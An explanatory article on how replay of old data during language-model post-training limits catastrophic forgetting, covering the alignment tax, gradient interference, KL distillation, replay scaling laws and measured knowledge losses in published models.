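# Replay during post-training and which capabilities language models keep

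## What is rehearsal, and what can a model lose in post-training?

Rehearsal, or replay, means training a neural network again on old material, or on a stand-in for it, while the network learns something new. The aim is to prevent forgetting, because a network that trains only on new material tends to get worse at what it could do before. The idea dates from around 1990, when psychologists were using small networks to model human memory. Rehearsal matters for large language models because developers train them in stages, and each later stage can damage what the earlier ones produced. Developers can't replay everything, so they have to choose what to include, and that choice may affect which knowledge and skills the finished model has.

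### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and out comes a probability for each token that might follow. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights with the help of a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's predictions were on a batch of examples. The usual loss for text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. Calculus then yields the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

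new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The loss is computed only on the examples in the current batch. A training step that improves a model's Welsh may also change weights that its arithmetic depends on, and the loss will not reflect any resulting errors in arithmetic unless the batch contains some arithmetic examples.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal but only continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts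 about 2009. Given the same prompt, the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B stopped after a two-sentence answer.

Post-training is all the training between those two behaviours. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model predicts the next token on examples of requests with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and the model mostly learns the format of question and answer. Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, then have the language model write answers and train it to favour the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes last. The model attempts problems that a program can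 check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This order is a convention, and developers depart from it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference training entirely when the goal is reasoning or work as an agent.

Post-training used to need little compute and data compared with pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.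 Even so, human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The share has since grown. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 5% as much computing time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and he expects the trend to continue at the leading laboratories. More post-training gives a model more opportunity to lose old abilities, though whether it does depends on the kind of training.

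RLHF normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's predictions at the start of the stage. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's current predictions and those earlier ones. This resembles replay because it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, but it applies only to the prompts in the current training set. If none of them concerns organic chemistry, the penalty constrains the model's chemistry only indirectly.

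### Forgetting

Forgetting means a fall in performance on something the model could do before a training stage, whatever the cause. Researchers measure it in different ways. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) average a model's scores over a set of general benchmarks and subtract the average after training from the average before. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat it as a change in the model's outputs on old data. The two measures can disagree, since outputs may change without any score falling. An average may also stay the same while one skill collapses and another improves, so studies that report each ability separately give better evidence of which abilities survive.

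*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the 1989 experiments that led McCloskey and Cohen to name the phenomenon catastrophic interference. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that have a one in them, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it knew them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums with a two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. In the human memory experiments they used for comparison, people who learned new partners for familiar nonsense syllables forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen traced the network's forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets it generalise.

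A network that memorised 34 sums is weak evidence about what a language model will forget. French's review already contains two findings that suggest forgetting can be less severe. McRae and Hetherington showed that when a network first trains on a random sample of a highly regular subject, later learning in that subject no longer causes catastrophic interference. Pretraining on a large share of the internet looks rather like that. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network could often relearn very quickly what it had apparently lost, so part of the old learning must still have been in the weights. This is called loss of access, which in a language model means that the knowledge is still there but ordinary prompting no longer brings it out. Later work found that some forgetting goes deeper than this, and a test score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

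Rehearsal, an early remedy for forgetting, mixes old items in with new ones during training. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins compared ways of doing this and found that it protected the old learning well. Robins also tried a variant, called pseudorehearsal, for cases where the old items are no longer available. Robins fed the trained network random inputs, recorded its outputs, and trained it on those pairs alongside the new material. This worked too, because the network's outputs reflect what it has learned even when the inputs are random.

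### The alignment tax

When the new training is meant to make a model helpful and safe, the loss of other abilities is called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the drop they saw after RLHF on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the drop by mixing some pretraining text back in. OpenAI argued that the loss matters in practice because developers are less likely to use alignment if it makes models worse at tasks people care about.

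*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) classifies the alignment tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting. In its experiments, the reward rose as RLHF proceeded, while translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined, so a single test could have shown either a gain or a loss, depending on when it was run. The problem has persisted despite better methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, reports that RLHF on an unfiltered set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness noticeably degraded other abilities, most visibly coding.

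Like alignment training, training on a programming language or on legal documents can cause a model to forget. The model may lose some of its alignment this way.

### Forms of replay

The simplest form of replay keeps part of the old training data and mixes it into the new. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, describes the usual arrangement, a buffer of past examples selected for importance or variety so that it stays small and representative. This is harder with language models because the old data is vast and often secret. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) could use stored examples because NVIDIA publishes the data behind Nemotron 3 Super, the model Drayson adapted to improve its Welsh and its knowledge of British customs.

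A developer can also draw fresh samples from the old distribution, using texts the model may never have seen from the same sources as its original training data. This is easy for anyone who has the pretraining collection, but outsiders must find a substitute. Marek and colleagues, for example, used OLMo 3's public training data in place of Llama 3's unpublished data.

Self-generated replay needs no old data because the model writes the examples itself before the new training begins. The method descends directly from Robins's pseudorehearsal. Marek and colleagues left the content up to a small Llama model by giving it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced plausible pretraining text, including a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Drayson instead gave the model chosen prompts, arguing that this lets a developer steer the replay towards the abilities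 worth keeping, such as conversation, instruction following and reasoning.

Distillation from an earlier version of the model is a choice of target and not of text, so it combines with any of these sources. Developers freeze a copy of the model before the new stage. The training then minimises a sum:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replay material

Here λ sets the weight given to the old material. With ordinary replay, the second term trains the model to predict the token that actually came next. With distillation, it trains the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token, usually by penalising the KL divergence between them. On text that the frozen copy generated, the two are equivalent on average, although distillation gives a less noisy signal. On text from other sources, they can differ sharply. When Marek and colleagues taught a Llama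 model the hardware language Verilog, ordinary replay of the substitute data made forgetting worse than no replay, while distillation on the same data nearly eliminated it. They suggest that ordinary replay made the model learn an unfamiliar collection of text, whereas distillation only trained it not to change.

The amount of replay also varies, and the replay share can depend on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. In Drayson's mixture, replay makes up 22% of the examples but, going by the token counts in the same report, only about a tenth of the tokens, because the recorded computer sessions that teach the new skills are so long.

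### Two versions of the thesis

The thesis that the choice of replay decides what a model keeps has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a model keeps only the abilities that developers rehearse and, given enough further training, loses the rest, whether or not anyone wanted that. In the weak form, rehearsal makes an ability more likely to survive or reduces how much it degrades. An unrehearsed ability may also survive, perhaps because the new training changed the model only slightly or because the new task uses that ability.

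Under the strong form, a developer could protect a model's safety by including safety examples in the replay mixture, and delete a dangerous skill by leaving out examples of it. Under the weak form, neither step is guaranteed to work.

One clear case of an ability that survives heavy post-training without rehearsal would refute the strong form of the thesis. Wolfe describes a possible case, in which researchers trained a vision-language model on seven datasets in succession with no replay. With supervised fine-tuning, the model lost much of its ability on the earlier tasks. With reinforcement learning, it finished about as accurate as a model trained on all seven datasets together. A defender of the thesis can answer that reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generated itself, which incidentally rehearses its old abilities. This answer has some merit, but if practising a new task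 counts as rehearsing the old ones, any ability that survives can be said to have been rehearsed, and no result could refute the thesis. A defender can also object that the training was too short, but this is fair only if the thesis includes some statement of how much training is enough.

An ability that disappears despite rehearsal doesn't refute the strong form, which holds that rehearsal is necessary but not that it is sufficient. It does show that replay can't always preserve an ability. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model almost to the limit of what it could store. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

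The weak form of the thesis is harder to refute. It is about the choice of replay material, so testing it requires training runs that differ only in what the developers replayed. Most studies instead compare replay with no replay, which can show that replay works but not whether the choice of material matters. If each ability fares equally well whichever material the developers pick, the weak form is false, even if replay is useful. Results like the Verilog one, where the model's own unprompted text protected its scores in science and general knowledge, are compatible with the choice mattering a great deal or hardly at all.

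### What people want kept, and what some want gone

Some of the things a model can lose matter for safety, and they fall into two groups. The first group contains what nearly everybody wants to keep, such as refusal. As OpenAI noted of InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions well is also easier to misuse, so it has to refuse some of them. Refusal is of little use unless the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. A model that has lost this ability may help with a poisoning, or it may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer, which is called over-refusal. The first group also includes calibrated confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. A model that loses calibration may know as much as before but mislead people about how far to trust it.

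The second group consists of hazardous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards leave the capability in the model. Forgetting is therefore of interest as a tool, because if post-training erodes whatever it does not rehearse, it might also erode hazardous capabilities.

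Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, from comparatively little data. Their knowledge of pathogens comes mostly from pretraining, where the same facts appear in textbooks, papers and news reports. One might therefore expect careless further training to weaken the refusals well before it affects the knowledge, but this is a conjecture that experiments need to test.

The groups also overlap, and virology belongs to both. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus enters a cell and which mutations help it spread, and a weapon maker would want the same information. A model also needs some virology to recognise and refuse dangerous questions that are innocently worded. If a developer left virology out of rehearsal and the model did lose it, the model would be less useful to doctors and possibly worse at judging which questions to refuse.

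## How does new training erase old abilities, and how does replay stop it?

When a model trains on a new task, the effect on an old skill depends on the angle between the skill's gradient and the new task's gradient. Replay helps preserve old skills by changing the direction of the training step.

### What one step does to an old skill

Call the new task's gradient g_new and the learning rate η, so that a plain gradient step moves the weights by −η × g_new. An old skill has a loss too, namely the loss on text that exercises it, and that loss has a gradient g_old. For a small step, calculus gives the change in the old loss:

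change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, the step improves the old skill along with the new task, but if it is negative, the step raises the old loss, an effect researchers call interference.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether this dot product predicts which facts a model forgets. They gave test questions to Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion weights, then trained each model on the questions it got wrong. Among the questions each model had originally got right and that had negative dot products, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the largest Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the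 second. Most of the 20 pairings of model and test showed a similar gap, but a Llama model on medical questions did not (12.6% against 11.1%), so the dot product doesn't fully explain forgetting.

The formula also assumes that each step uses only the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that blends the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones, so the relevant quantity is the dot product between g_old and the step that Adam actually takes. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, analysed such steps in models with 135 to 600 million weights that first learned to classify the sentiment of a text and then to sort news by topic. In all 13 runs that they analysed step by step, the current gradient on balance made the old answers more probable, while the stored gradients made them less probable. Using only the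 current gradient would therefore have predicted the wrong sign for the change in the old task's loss. With Adam's actual step in the formula, the first-order estimate explained most of the rise in 17 of 19 large jumps in that loss.

The same experiments show why a rise in loss is hard to interpret. Three of the models finished with zero accuracy on the sentiment task because they always ranked some other token above both of the old answers. When Ruscio and colleagues limited the models to those two answers, they chose correctly 63% to 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so much of the forgetting was a loss of access to an ability the models still partly had.

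### Why a stable average can hide a loss

Pretraining lowers the average loss over a whole collection of text until it can barely fall further, so the gradient of that average ends up close to zero. The gradients for individual skills can still be large and cancel one another, because a change that would help with French poetry would hurt other skills. The first training step on a new task may therefore barely change the average loss while making some skills better and others worse.

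The average does suffer as training goes on, because the weights move away from the point where the gradients cancelled. The next term in the expansion describes this:

change in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the total movement of the weights, and H (the Hessian) is a table of how fast the gradient changes as each weight moves. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, rewrite the expression as half the squared distance times the curvature in the direction of travel. Moving twice as far in the same direction causes four times as much forgetting, but a model can move far in a flat direction and forget little. The approximation holds only near the starting point. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that an earlier bound on forgetting, based on the same expansion, no longer gives a useful limit once the weights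 travel far. In that paper's experiments, sharper curvature still went with more forgetting at those distances.

If curvature matters, a model that finishes pretraining in a flat region of the loss should forget less. Watts and colleagues steered models towards such regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. For the same progress on code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with this method and about 0.5 with the standard one. They also applied the method to only the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B, an open model that had already seen 4 trillion. This reduced forgetting on general benchmarks by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. So part of what a model keeps through post-training depends on how it was pretrained.

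### How replay changes the step

Replay adds the loss on old material, with weight λ, to the loss on the new task. The gradients add in the same way, and the effect on any old skill becomes:

change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new + λ × g_old · g_replay)

If the replay material exercises a skill, the last product is that skill's gradient multiplied by itself, which can't be negative. Replay therefore protects that skill if it has enough weight and the training steps are small enough. For any other skill, the last product could be positive or negative.

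Replaying one skill can make another deteriorate faster, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the new task's gradient is (1, 0), skill A's is (−0.6, 0.8) and skill B's is (−0.6, −0.8). Without replay, each skill's gradient has a dot product of −0.6 with the new task's gradient, so both skills get worse at the same rate. Replaying A with weight 1 makes the combined gradient (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8). The dot product for A is now −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = +0.40, so A improves. For B it is −0.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.88, so B gets worse faster than it did without replay.

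| Replay | Combined gradient | New task | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | +1.00 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| A with weight 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.88 |
| A and B with weight ½ each | (0.4, 0) | +0.40 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The last three columns are dot products, so a positive number means improvement. With a learning rate of 0.1, B's loss rises by 0.06 without replay and by 0.088 when replay covers only A. The bottom row splits the same total replay weight between both skills. Both still decline, but much less than without replay, and the new task improves at the same rate as in the row above.

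Suppose also that the rest of the pretraining data has a combined gradient of (1.2, 0). The old gradients then sum to zero, as they roughly should after long pretraining, so the first-order changes in the old losses also sum to zero in every row of the table. A developer who tracked only the total pretraining loss would see no difference between the three choices at this step.

Replaying one skill can harm another, as in this invented example, but the example can't be used to estimate how often that happens. In a network with very many weights, two unrelated gradients may be nearly perpendicular, with a dot product close to zero. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compared the gradient of a rare task with that of ordinary text, on a selected set of neurons. The similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and practically zero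 in one with a billion. If the gradients of A and B were perpendicular, replaying A would neither harm nor protect B, which would still have its original −0.6.

Related material is less likely to be perpendicular. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) considers three explanations for why a model forgets facts when it learns new ones: a general shift towards ungrounded answers, a shortage of storage, and interference between overlapping internal representations. It concludes from controlled experiments with synthetic facts that semantic overlap drives the interference. That would put the material most similar to the new task at most risk, which is one reason to look for rules for choosing replay examples.

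### Matching tokens and matching probabilities

A short calculation shows why next-token replay and a KL penalty agree on average when the frozen copy wrote the text. Let p be the probability that the frozen copy gives to a whole text, and q the probability that the model in training gives to it. Averaging over texts that the frozen copy writes,

KL divergence = average of log p − average of log q

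The frozen copy never changes, so the first term is constant and has zero gradient. The second term, including its minus sign, is the average next-token loss on self-generated text. The two objectives therefore have the same expected gradient.

Next-token training and the KL penalty differ on any single batch. Suppose that after some opening the frozen copy gives "tea" a probability of 70% and "coffee" 30%. Next-token training uses only the word that was sampled, so three times in ten it pushes the model towards "coffee". The pushes towards the two words cancel only over many samples. The KL penalty uses both probabilities every time, so if the model in training still splits them 70 to 30, the gradient at that point is exactly zero. Marek and colleagues think the sampling noise in next-token training, together with small batches, explains why the KL penalty did better in their experiments.

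A KL penalty therefore has no effect on the first step, when the model and its frozen copy are still identical. It counteracts drift only after the predictions have started to change. The example with skills A and B describes ordinary next-token replay, where A's gradient affects the updates from the start.

Next-token replay on text from another collection also changes the model's weights from the start, because the model's loss on that text is not at a minimum. That may be why such replay increased forgetting in the Verilog experiment.

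### Replaying a model's own text

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn, all using three-digit numbers: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1,000. Without replay, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed when training on the next one began. To add replay, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it write examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples eliminated the forgetting. This is an easy case for replay because a model that has mastered addition can write correct sums that look just like its training data.

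In the second experiment, which used ordinary language, they pretrained a model of 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. They then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, repeating the data until the validation loss stopped improving. To minimize forgetting, they used a low learning rate (0.00001) and a heavy replay weight (λ = 10). The KL penalty preserved the pretraining loss best, whether it used real pretraining text or self-generated text, and next-token replay was a close second. They also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. It learned less and forgot more, although people often expect it to forget less because it changes less.

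The Verilog experiment is closest to a developer's situation because the model had already been post-trained. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a cleaned set of about 200,000 circuit descriptions paired with code. They measured learning by next-token accuracy on held-out Verilog, and forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty worked equally well on the model's own text and on the substitute data.

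This is good evidence that replay can work without the original data, but weaker evidence about which abilities survive. An average over three knowledge tests would not show whether a model had stopped refusing harmful requests, and a rare skill may hardly appear in text that a model writes unprompted. Most of the other experiments in the work used models with at most 46 million weights, and most involved a single new task.

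### Spare capacity and learning rate

Replay can prevent forgetting only if the weights can change in a way that improves the new ability without harming the old ones. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The tiny model that could improve its Spanish only at the expense of its English was that size and had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight. Another model of the same size was trained on only about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of compute, and it could later improve its Spanish without losing any English.

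They then varied the strength of the KL penalty across models that differed in size and length of pretraining. Every model reached the target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, but forgot a great deal of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, although adding replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did.

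Limited storage may not fully explain forgetting. Watts and colleagues also found that standard models became more fragile with longer pretraining, but their flatter models didn't, at least up to about 3,200 tokens per weight. Two models of the same size and amount of training can therefore forget very different amounts. Some forgetting that seems to happen because a model is full may instead happen because it is in a sharp region of the loss. At 17,000 tokens per weight, the storage limit may well contribute too, but these experiments can't separate the two causes.

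The learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning both affect forgetting, but in opposite directions. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models at various rates until they all reached the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them until they reached that loss on Spanish. Models forgot least with a high rate in pretraining and a low rate in fine-tuning. The pretraining result fits the curvature account. Gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds about 2 divided by the learning rate, so a high rate tends to keep a model out of sharp regions. Watts and colleagues also found that higher peak rates in pretraining led to less forgetting later, even when those rates made the base model slightly worse.

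Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is slow, and below a certain point, halving the rate doubles the number of steps without protecting old abilities any further. When Marek and colleagues mixed replay data into the training batches, models could train at a high rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

### How much replay is enough

The most systematic answer comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, who ran 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, 12 kinds of text including legal opinions, emails and code, and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new data. The replay share was 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%, drawn fresh from the pretraining collection. They stopped each run where the loss on held-out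 new text was lowest. One formula predicted the resulting pretraining loss with an average error of about 0.5%:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of distinct new tokens and p the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data, because training takes longer, and decreases with model size. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the model's size.

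Bethune and colleagues conclude that a replay share of 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, but in their fits the effect of that share varies widely with the fine-tuning text. For a collection of mathematics problems unlike most pretraining text, B is 9,135, so 1% replay acts like a 92-fold increase in model size and cuts the middle term to about one twenty-eighth of its value. For Wikipedia, B is only 287, and the same share cuts the term roughly in half. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia also causes less forgetting to begin with, because Wikipedia resembles the pretraining data. The last constant, E, is about 0.05 for every kind of text and doesn't change with replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the fine-tuning learning rate, which undoes some of the benefit of slowly lowering the rate at the end of pretraining.

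The absolute amounts of replayed text are small. One run reached its best point after only about 600,000 replayed tokens. But variety mattered. When a run had a small pool of replay text and plenty of new data, the model trained on the pool many times over, overfitted to it and forgot more.

A replay share of 1% corresponds to a λ of about 0.01, a thousandth of the weight that Marek and colleagues used in their mathematics run. Even this small share can keep the weights from drifting far. A plausible reason is that the pretraining gradient, which is near zero at the start, grows as the weights drift. It grows fastest in the steep directions, where drift does the most damage, so a small multiple of it can come to balance the new task's gradient.

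Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found that a much larger share of general text worked best. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, they trained the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 for a billion tokens on mixtures of general web text and mathematics. A mixture with about 60% general text gave the best balance between school mathematics problems and MMLU. They had also estimated the best share without further training, by measuring how large a step the model could take on each mixture before its loss on other material rose, and got about 70%. The best recipe for mathematics alone used little general text and a high learning rate, but it did worse on MMLU.

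The two results are compatible. Bethune and colleagues used little new data and a low learning rate, and they aimed to keep loss low on average pretraining text. Kalra and colleagues trained a larger model more aggressively and aimed for good scores on two particular tests. No single share of replay data is right for every stage of training. Neither study compares different replay material at a fixed share, so developers can't use these results to decide which material to replay.

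Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) tested replay over longer training in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each, and extended one model's training to Arabic and Japanese. Old text filled 0, 25 or 50% of each batch. For the model with 560 million weights, the final loss across the first three languages was about 3.3 without replay and 3.0 with 50% replay. A model nearly twice the size with no replay did about as well as the smaller one with 50%. A 25% share of old text requires a third more processing for each new token, and a 50% share requires double. Based on the trends they fitted, adding 25% replay was a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but increasing replay from 25 to 50% was not.

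Abbes and colleagues combined replay with Reptile, which is meant to make the gradients of different batches agree. Every 500 batches, Reptile undoes nine-tenths of the weights' recent movement. In theory, repeating this favours weights at which the gradients of different batches have positive dot products, so that learning one thing helps with another. Replay at 50% together with Reptile gave the least forgetting at every model size. On three English benchmarks, the 560-million-weight model averaged 67.5 with 25% replay and Reptile, 66.4 with the replay alone and 65.4 with Reptile alone. The billion-weight model gained little on average from the combination. These results don't establish that better-aligned gradients are the cause, because Reptile also shortens the distance the weights travel, and by the curvature formula that alone would reduce forgetting.

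### When replay helps the new task

In the example with two weights, replay slowed the new task, whose dot product fell from 1 to 0.4. But replay can also help a model learn the new task, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models of 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, only 4 million of which came from the target domain. They carefully tuned the baseline, including how many times it repeated the target data, and shortened pretraining so that adding replay did not increase the total number of steps.

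With the best replay share, the models did better on held-out text from the target domain. Kotha and Liang measure the gain as data efficiency, or how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same loss. It was 1.87 times for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. When they used a single learning-rate schedule for both stages, as developers often do late in pretraining, the gain reached 2.06 times.

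Replay slows progress in the example but improves results here because the example describes one step on the training data, whereas Kotha and Liang measured performance on new text after many passes through a small dataset. A model trained that way easily overfits, and replay limits this. They reproduced the effect in a simple linear regression with noisy data, where a little old data kept the model from fitting the noise. A standard penalty on large coefficients worked even better than replay in the regression, but the nearest equivalent for language models did not work as well as replay. They also suggest that replay may help by reducing the jump in loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning or by giving the model more time to recover from it.

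The benefit carried over to larger models. Replaying general instruction data while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. This helped more than replaying demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset, even though those demonstrations were more similar to the task. Replaying general web text while teaching the model Basque raised its accuracy on common-sense questions in Basque by up to 2%.

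Replay helped most when the model had previously been trained on little data from the target domain. When three-quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) adds that replay is no substitute for this early exposure, since models whose pretraining included the specialist text kept their advantage at every replay setting tested.

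## How much do language models forget in ordinary post-training, and what goes?

To study forgetting, researchers usually cause it deliberately by training a model on a narrow task and watching older skills decline. This is a good way to study the mechanism, but it does not show how much a typical published model has lost. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured published models directly in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared nearly 30 pairs, each consisting of one model before and after a stage of further training, on the same questions from about 100 sub-benchmarks.

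### Counting lost and gained answers

Because gains can hide losses in an average, Harmon and colleagues compare answers question by question. Let F be the share of all questions that the model got right before the stage and wrong after it, and G the share that it got wrong before and right after. Then:

accuracy after − accuracy before = G − F

Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 four-option questions right. After training, it misses 10 of those 70 but gets 12 of the other 30 right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, although 22 answers have changed.

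Some of those changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, one lucky guess then goes with every three wrong ones, so the lucky share is (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1). They subtract the flips that luck would produce:

F_chance = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

corrected forgetting = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

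In the example, F_chance is 0.30/3 × 0.28 = 2.8%, which leaves a loss of 7.2% of the questions. We subtract the same 2.8% from the gains, so the net change is still two points. The first factor, 0.30/3, is the estimated share of questions the model got right by guessing at the start. Subtracting that 10% from the 70% it answered correctly gives an estimate of 60% for what it knew, so the 7.2% loss is 12% of that knowledge.

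The correction is rough. It multiplies the lucky answers by the overall error rate after training, which is too small a correction because a model that had to guess a question before will probably have to guess it again, and guesses are wrong three times in four. On the other hand, models often repeat the same guess, which produces fewer flips than random guessing would. The results for Intellect-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, give an idea of the remaining noise. Harmon and colleagues think training hardly changed this model, and they measured 1.3% lost and 1.4% gained. A weaker model would probably show more noise because it has to guess more often. They also tried a stricter count that required repeated runs to agree, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

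### Losses by stage, size and subject

The table gives a selection of the results of Harmon and colleagues. All figures are percentages of the questions, after the correction for guessing.

| Further training | Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
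| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, little data | LIMO 32B | 74.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, much mixed data | OpenThinker2 32B | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning, much data, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Much data, mathematics only | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss of 10 to 20% of the questions moderate and anything smaller low. By that standard, most of these stages cause low forgetting overall, whereas most of the earlier studies they list reported high levels. The standard understates forgetting in small models because it counts losses as a share of all questions, and small models never knew many of the answers. The Qwen model with 3 billion weights lost about 17% of what it had known, and the one with 32 billion about 9%.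 The loss also fell with size in the s1.1 family, which had light reasoning training, from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion.

Models lost the most after training on large amounts of data from a single field. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its parent model's knowledge. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the mix of data matters more than whether developers use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and they suggest that training on broad data rehearses more of the old knowledge. That would support the thesis that rehearsal determines what a model keeps. But the models also differ in parent, size, amount of data and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth. The first OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, which both have 7 billion weights and the same parent, lost 12.6% and 8.4%.

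Those two models also show that how far the weights move is a poor guide to forgetting. The first OpenThinker moved by 1.8% of the overall size of its parent's weights, and OpenThinker3 moved by about 20% yet forgot less. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B moved by 87% and lost only 7.6% of the questions. These models may have moved in flat directions, although the curvature formula is unreliable at such distances.

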